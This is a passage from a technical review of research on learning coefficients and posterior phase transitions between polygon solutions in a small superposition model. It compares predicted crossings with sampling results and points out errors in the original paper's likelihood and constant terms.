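The exact results cover polygons with up to eight corners. When c is between 9 and 203 and not a multiple of 4, Chen and colleagues found no regular c-gon that is a critical point, and they conjecture that the same holds for larger c. When c is a multiple of 4, they plotted the two equations up to c = 204 and found a solution every time, so they conjecture that the c-gon is always a critical point.

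The first conjecture is false as worded. The search covered only polygons in which every feature less than 90° away interferes, which leaves out a regular 9-gon where only the nearest neighbors do. The second neighbors in a 9-gon are 80° apart, and a sufficiently negative bias can block them while letting the nearest neighbors through. With C = cos 40°, the two conditions given earlier have the solution t ≈ 0.590, l ≈ 1.617 and b ≈ −1.543. This solution is consistent because cos 80° ≈ 0.17 is below t, so the second neighbors are blocked. By the symmetry argument, this 9-gon is a critical point. Whether it is also a local minimum depends on its second derivatives.

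Neither conjecture is likely to matter much for the posterior. The nine corners contribute a total of 3.87, so with nine features the 9-gon has a loss of 0.143, compared with 0.139 for the 7-gon. For c = 12, one of the solutions that Chen and colleagues list, with l = 1.03322 and b = −0.46654, has a loss of 0.196, compared with 0.187 for the 7-gon.

### What goes wrong at the 4-gon

With four features, the 4-gon reproduces every input exactly, so its loss is zero. Its biases are zero, which puts every output right at the threshold where interference begins. If one bias b moves below zero, H rises by 3b² to leading order, because the output is wrong only when its own feature is on. If b moves above zero, the output also responds when either neighboring feature is on, and H rises by 9b². The second derivative is therefore 6 on the negative side and 18 on the positive side. Similarly, a pair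 of neighbors closer than 90° by a small angle δ adds 2δ² to H, while a pair farther apart than 90° adds nothing.

The loss has a first derivative at the 4-gon but no well-defined second derivative, so Watanabe's theorem does not apply there. Chen and colleagues divide the neighborhood into regions where a single formula for the loss holds, and count the curved directions in each. The count is 8, 9, 10 or 11, which gives λ = 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5 depending on the direction of approach. For a 4-gon with one dead corner, λ is 3, 3.5, 4 or 4.5.

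The volume of near-optimal parameters gives a single value of λ for the standard 4-gon, which has eleven independent coordinates: four lengths, four biases and three angles. Multiplying all eleven deviations by s multiplies H by s², to leading order, in every region. H is also positive in every direction. It could vanish to this order only if the lengths and biases stayed fixed and no angle fell below 90°, but the four angles add up to 360°, so they would all have to stay at 90°. The parameters with H ≤ ε therefore form a fixed shape whose size is proportional to √ε. Their volume is proportional to ε^(11/2), so λ = 5.5, in agreement with (3c − 1)/2.

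The smaller values come from counting the directions in which the loss rises without considering the shape of each region. For example, where negative biases block all interference, the loss doesn't depend on the angles, so the count gives eight directions and λ = 4. But an angle in this region can fall below 90° only by about as much as the biases have moved, so as ε shrinks, the range of the angles shrinks with the biases, just as if the loss rose in those directions.

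Chen and colleagues say they do not know the theoretical coefficients of the 4-gons when c is greater than 4, although their table for c = 5 repeats the four values from c = 4. The volume argument extends to the standard 4-gon in these cases. Each unused bias is free, as in the 5-gon, but an unused arrow of length r adds r² to H, because the represented outputs have no negative bias to block its leak. Each unused feature therefore adds two directions in which H grows quadratically, which raises λ by 1, so λ is 6.5 for c = 5 and 7.5 for c = 6.

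For c = 6, the sampled estimate is 5.3, with a standard deviation of only 0.04. The estimates for the other 4-gons range from 0, with four dead corners, to 6.2, with two positive biases and no dead corners. At solutions with a high loss, a chain can move into a region with a lower loss, which lowers the estimate and sometimes makes it negative. Chen and colleagues discard chains if more than 5% of their samples have a lower loss than the starting point, but the remaining chains can still include some of these samples, which may explain part of the gap.

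The difference affects the predicted transitions. If the 4-gon's λ at c = 6 is 5.3, the 4-gon is simpler than the 5-gon, and the posterior could prefer it at small n. If its λ is 7.5, the 4-gon has both a higher loss and a higher learning coefficient than the 5-gon, and only the constant terms could favor it.

### Other inputs

These results are for features with varying strengths that occur one at a time. Neubauer and Assis trained the same network with c = 6 on features that are either 0 or 1. They report that the best solution when exactly one feature is on is a hexagon with l = √2 and b = −1. Its outputs are exact, since the active feature gives 2 − 1 = 1 and its neighbors give 1 − 1 = 0.

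They note that this hexagon differs from the lowest-loss solution in Chen and colleagues' paper, and quote Chen's explanation that the paper left out the hexagon because the loss is not analytic there. The hexagon does lie on a threshold, but the inputs are a better explanation for the difference. With uniform strengths, the same weights have a loss of 0.083, higher than the 5-gon's, and they are not a critical point, because raising the biases slightly lowers the loss.

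With on/off inputs, two dimensions can store any number of features without error. This works if the arrows are long enough that l²·(1 − cos(360°/c)) ≥ 1 and b = 1 − l². The active output is then exactly 1, and every other output is zero. The size of a useful polygon is therefore limited because a negative bias blocks weak signals.

Neubauer and Assis also let more than one feature be on at once, and trained 200 networks from each of two kinds of starting point at every setting. Their sparsity S equals 1 when exactly one feature is on. The lowest-loss solutions they found were hexagons for S from 0.964 to 1, a pentagon with one axis of symmetry at 0.938, and various 4-gons at 0.811.

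## Polygon transitions in the superposition model: prediction against sampling

With six features, the 6-gon has a lower loss and a higher learning coefficient than the 5-gon, so the posterior should move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon as data accumulate. Chen and colleagues calculated the sample size at which this should happen, then sampled the posterior to check the prediction.

### The predicted crossing

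The 6-gon's loss is lower by 0.06874 − 0.04819 = 0.02055, and its learning coefficient is higher by 8.5 − 7 = 1.5. For the constant term, Chen and colleagues use only the prior, which gives every weight and bias an independent standard normal distribution. Up to a constant that cancels between phases, the negative logarithm of this prior at a parameter is half the sum of its squared entries. That is 6.378 at the 6-gon, which has longer arrows and more negative biases, and 3.624 at the 5-gon. The second number is a lower bound, since the 5-gon's sixth bias can take any negative value. The difference, 2.7535, favors the 5-gon. The free energies are equal when

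0.02055·n = 1.5·log n + 2.7535,

which gives n ≈ 601. Without the prior term, the crossing would be at n ≈ 445. The next table follows the difference in free energy through the transition, assuming that no other phase has appreciable mass.

| n | 0.02055·n | 1.5·log n + 2.7535 | F₆ − F₅ | Posterior share of the 5-gon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8.2 | 11.7 | 3.5 | 97% |
| 500 | 10.3 | 12.1 | 1.8 | 86% |
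| 601 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 700 | 14.4 | 12.6 | −1.8 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 20.6 | 13.1 | −7.4 | 0.06% |

The 5⁺-gon should never hold most of the posterior, because it overtakes the 5-gon only at n ≈ 1,594, long after the 6-gon has become dominant.

### The sampling experiment

For each sample size, Chen and colleagues generated ten datasets. They ran six NUTS chains on each from random starting points, discarded the first 500 steps and kept every tenth of the next 5,000. This left 3,000 draws per dataset.

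They assigned each draw to a phase by its number of positive biases and the number of corners of its convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains the tips of all six arrows. For example, a draw with five corners counts as a 5-gon if it has no positive bias and as a 5⁺-gon if it has one.

Averaged over the ten datasets, the 5-gon was ahead until somewhere between n = 600 and n = 700, and the 6-gon was ahead after that. Chen and colleagues conclude that the formula correctly predicts the transition.

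To check the counting rule, they plotted the samples with t-SNE, which draws similar points close together in two dimensions. Their distance measure ignored rotations of the whole figure and the order of the features. Samples from the clusters at n = 500, 700 and 1,000 matched the polygons the rule had assigned, and the 5⁺-gons formed small clusters of their own. Some of the 5-gons had a short sixth arrow, as the theory allows.

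Ten datasets is a small sample for a transition this sensitive to the data. For a 5-gon that omits a particular feature, the accumulated loss gap at n = 600 has a mean of 12.3 and a standard deviation of about 4. A change of one standard deviation moves the crossing by more than 200 data points. This spread may also explain why a cluster of 5-gons was still visible at n = 1,000, where the formula predicts only about two 5-gons in 3,000 draws.

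### A missing factor of one half

The paper states a likelihood proportional to exp(−½‖x − f(x)‖²), but the loss gap of 0.02055 comes from L, which leaves out the ½. If the likelihood is as stated, the loss gap is 0.010275 and the same equation gives a crossing at n ≈ 1,317. In that case, the 5-gon should still have held more than 99% of the posterior at n = 650, where the sampled posterior was switching.

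Two explanations could reconcile the formulas. The sampler may have used exp(−‖x − f(x)‖²), the likelihood for noise of variance ½, in which case the prediction of 601 is correct and the written likelihood is a mistake. Or the sampler may have used the written likelihood, in which case the prediction is off by a factor of two and agrees with the samples only by accident. The appendix on sampling refers back to the likelihood with the ½, which supports the second explanation. Susan Wei, one of the paper's authors, lists only the October 2023 preprint of the work by Chen and colleagues, with no corrected version. Running the sampler once with each likelihood would resolve the discrepancy.

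### The rest of the constant term

The agreement at 601 also depends on the assumption that the prior is the main part of the constant. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the lower-order terms are not well understood. For these two polygons, those terms can be estimated because the loss has a closed form and both solutions are minimally singular.

The formula's largest omission is the width of the valleys. A direction in which the loss has second derivative a contributes a factor √(2π/(an)) to the integral, and the formula keeps only the 1/√n. Since L is H/18, a direction in which H has second derivative h contributes √(36π/(hn)). The 6-gon has three more of these directions than the 5-gon, which lowers its free energy by 1.5·log(36π) ≈ 7.1 relative to the formula. Differences between the second derivatives of H at the two polygons offset about 1.1 of this. The remaining corrections are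 small. The features can be arranged around the 5-gon in slightly more ways, and the prior-weighted volume in which the sixth arrow and bias can move is close to 1. Together, these corrections change the constant from +2.75 to about −3.3.

The formula's second omission is the variation between features in a real sample. It uses the expected loss, which is the same whichever feature the 5-gon omits. At n = 600, each feature is active about 100 times, and omitting it raises the total loss by the sum of its squared strengths, which has a mean of 33 and a standard deviation of 4.3. The posterior concentrates on the 5-gon whose omitted feature adds the least loss, typically about 5 below the mean. This advantage is partly offset because most of the posterior is then on only one of the six possible 5-gons. The 5-gon therefore lasts longer than the expected loss implies.

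The table shows how the predicted crossing changes as each piece is added.

| Included in the calculation | Crossing with the loss L | Crossing with ½L |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and λ | 445 | 1,010 |
| Prior at the two polygons | 601 | 1,317 |
| Widths of the valleys | about 240 | about 490 |
| Choice of the omitted feature | about 400 | about 650 |

The last two rows are rough because they were calculated by treating each valley as a parabola. At a few hundred data points, the 6-gon's valley is long in the direction where all the arrows lengthen and the biases fall. Correcting for this could move the crossings by perhaps 100 data points.

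Even so, the estimate with the written likelihood is closer to the observed switch between 600 and 700 than the estimate without the ½. This suggests that the sampler did use the ½, and that the published prediction came out right because two errors cancelled. One error doubled the loss gap and the other gave the constant the wrong sign. The evidence for a transition from the 5-gon to the 6-gon comes from the samples, so these errors don't affect it. The claim that the leading terms and the prior are enough to locate the transition is less well supported, because the constant moves the crossing by hundreds of data points.

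### Four and five features

Chen and colleagues argue that with four features the 4-gon must dominate at every n, because it has zero loss and no 3-gon does. In their samples, the 4-gon dominates at every n tested.

At small n, a simpler solution with a higher loss can have a lower free energy than one with zero loss. A 4-gon with one dead corner has a loss of 1/12 and, by the paper's count, a λ between 3 and 4.5, compared with 5.5 for the standard 4-gon. Based on loss and λ alone, the standard 4-gon would overtake it somewhere between n ≈ 46 and n ≈ 150. The samples cannot rule out such a crossing, because for c = 4 the rule counts only the corners of the hull, so a dead corner that still sticks out counts as part of a 4-gon.

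With five features, the formula predicts a transition from the 4-gon, with a loss of 0.06667, to the 5-gon, with a loss of 0.01583 and λ = 7. The prior term favors the 4-gon by at most 1.624. The 4-gon's learning coefficient is less clear, because Chen and colleagues list four values for it. Solving the equation for each value gives the following crossings.

| λ of the 4-gon | Δλ | Critical sample size |
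|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 383 |
| 4.5 | 2.5 | 315 |
| 5 | 2 | 249 |
| 5.5 | 1.5 | 186 |
| 6.5 (from the volume of near-optimal parameters) | 0.5 | 74 |

Halving the loss would roughly double each crossing. In both the theoretical and the sampled curves, the 5-gon replaces the 4-gon, so the predicted direction of the transition is right. But the paper's own values give predictions from about 190 to 380, which is too wide a range to confirm the formula, and the valley widths are missing here too.

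The 4⁺-gon is a better test because the prediction for it does not depend on which of the four values is correct. Its loss, 0.05667, is lower than the 4-gon's, but its λ is higher by 1 on every count. It overtakes the 4-gon only at n ≈ 650, when the 5-gon is already far ahead of both. Chen and colleagues predicted that the 4⁺-gon would never dominate, and it never did in the samples.

### Where the sampling breaks down

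Chen and colleagues trust their phase counts at c = 6 only above n = 400. At smaller n, high-loss solutions, such as 4-gons with dead corners and perhaps others that nobody has classified, hold a noticeable share of the posterior. The posterior also spreads out, so more draws lie far from any polygon or near the boundary between two regions, where a small change in one arrow alters the number of corners. Chen and colleagues therefore advise against reading much into the match between theory and experiment for n between 100 and 400.

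This affects the earlier transitions the formula predicts. With an estimated λ for the 4⁺-gon, the formula puts the transition from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon at n ≈ 380, or 327 without the prior term. Both values lie in the range where the counts are unreliable. The 4-gon curves in the theoretical plot also depend on sampled estimates of λ.

At large n the posterior narrows around each solution, so the chains get stuck in one phase. At n = 4,000, most chains began in the 5⁺-gon phase and rarely left, and only one of them found the 6-gon. The 6-gon's share of the draws mostly reflected how many chains had started there. According to the formula, the 6-gon's free energy at this sample size is lower than the 5⁺-gon's by about 52, or 24 with the halved loss, so almost every draw should be a 6-gon.

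To check for this failure, Chen and colleagues plotted the loss and phase of every draw in order and looked for chains that stayed in one phase while others visited several. They found none at the sample sizes used for the transition, and at n = 1,000 every chain visited the minor phases as well as the 6-gon. The usable range of n therefore runs from about 400 to somewhere below 4,000. The transition from the 5-gon to the 6-gon lies inside this range, near its lower end.

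A learning coefficient λ cannot be negative, but at very degenerate 4-gons the SGLD estimator returned negative values with its standard step size. Adjusting the step size to the degeneracy of each point corrects this. Chen and colleagues instead kept one setting for every training run, because nobody knows in advance which solution the network will reach. They argue that the order of the estimates is still right, with lower values at more degenerate points. Free energy curves also need accurate values, since an error of ½ in λ shifts the free energy by about 3 at n = 500.

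### Polygons in training

The same polygons appear when the network learns by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in steps to reduce the loss on small batches of data. Chen and colleagues trained the six-feature network on 1,000 data points with 30 random seeds, starting near a 4-gon so that the runs would pass through high-loss solutions. In the runs with a sudden drop in loss, the loss stayed level for long periods at values that match the classified polygons, and the estimated λ rose at each drop. One run went from a 4-gon variant to the 4⁺-gon and then to the 5-gon, and others ended at the standard 4-gon or at a 4-gon with dead corners. Another 400 runs, started from posterior draws at n = 100, settled at the same loss levels. But no run moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although the 6-gon has the lowest loss and the posterior shows this transition most clearly. Posterior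 mass depends on volume and loss wherever the solutions lie, but training has to follow a path between them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the move may have only a small probability at each step.

Chen and colleagues therefore propose a one-way link, which they call the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. If training moves from one phase to another, the posterior's preference also shifts between those phases at some sample size. Since training lowers the loss, the main requirement is that λ rises. They compared free energy curves for each observed move and found support for all but two, which they call inconclusive. Both begin at 4-gons with several dead corners, and their predicted crossings come at such small n that slight changes in λ or the constants decide whether they exist. The support for the other moves also depends on the estimates for the 4-gons. The move from the 4⁺-gon to the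 5-gon has an antecedent near n = 380 if λ is about 5 at the 4⁺-gon. Counting volume as for the standard 4-gon instead gives λ = 8, which is above the 5-gon's 7, and the formula then has no crossing at any realistic sample size. The hypothesis has passed a weak test on one small network, and the estimated coefficients may be too low for the 4-gons, where they most affect the result.

Lakkapragada tested a different link, between free energy and the time a transition takes. The hypothesis, adapted from the Arrhenius equation for chemical reaction rates, is that the number of training steps between two stages is proportional to exp(β·ΔF), where ΔF is the free energy at the earlier stage minus that at the later one and β depends on settings such as the learning rate. Lakkapragada trained 60 superposition models for 4,500 steps each and counted a transition wherever the smoothed loss fell by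 at least 10% of its total decrease. The plot of the logarithm of the time against ΔF sloped upward, but it sloped downward with a cruder detection method that didn't use smoothing. The transition times also fell into three clusters. Lakkapragada attributes these partly to the detection method and calls the experiment inconclusive.

The hypothesis is hard to test in this form. With a positive β, the printed formula predicts an upward slope, yet the paper counts a downward slope in an earlier modular addition experiment as support. In chemistry, moreover, the rate depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the difference between their energies. Lakkapragada names the estimation of such barriers as future work. The experiment also does not show a posterior transition. It fixes the number of data points, follows a single run over training steps, and assigns a free energy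 to the weights the run visits, so the posterior does not shift from one phase to another.

In September 2026, Guo, Liu and Gore, in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, mapped a transition in much larger versions of the network. Their models have 10,000 features, about 50 of which are active at once in the main experiment. The researchers vary the width, which is the number of hidden dimensions. In narrow networks, trained weights split the features into two groups, one with arrows of appreciable length and one with arrows of length close to zero, even though all features are equally frequent and equally important. As the width grows, the share of represented features rises continuously until it reaches 1 at a critical width. The researchers measure this share by applying the same kind of ratio as Plummer's effective number of active units to the squared lengths of the arrows.

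Their explanation compares the loss from omitting a feature with the loss from representing it. Omitting a feature adds the same loss at any width, while representing it causes interference with the others, which falls as the width grows and rises with the number of active features. The two losses are comparable when the width is of order E·log(N/E), where E is the average number of active features and N is the total number. Experiments with different values of E agree with this scaling. If some features are more frequent than others, this critical width increases, and the rarest features are represented last.

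This transition changes which solution has the lowest loss, so it would occur even with unlimited data, and it involves neither a posterior nor a learning coefficient. Its counterpart among the polygons is at c = 8, where the 7-gon has a lower loss than the 8-gon and the best solution in two dimensions leaves out one feature. At c = 6, the 5-gon leaves out a feature because a few hundred data points are not enough for the 6-gon's better fit to outweigh its complexity. In a network with thousands of features, representing one more feature changes the share represented by only 1/10,000, so growth in the share looks continuous. With six features, adding one turns one polygon into another, and the posterior can move between them in one visible step.
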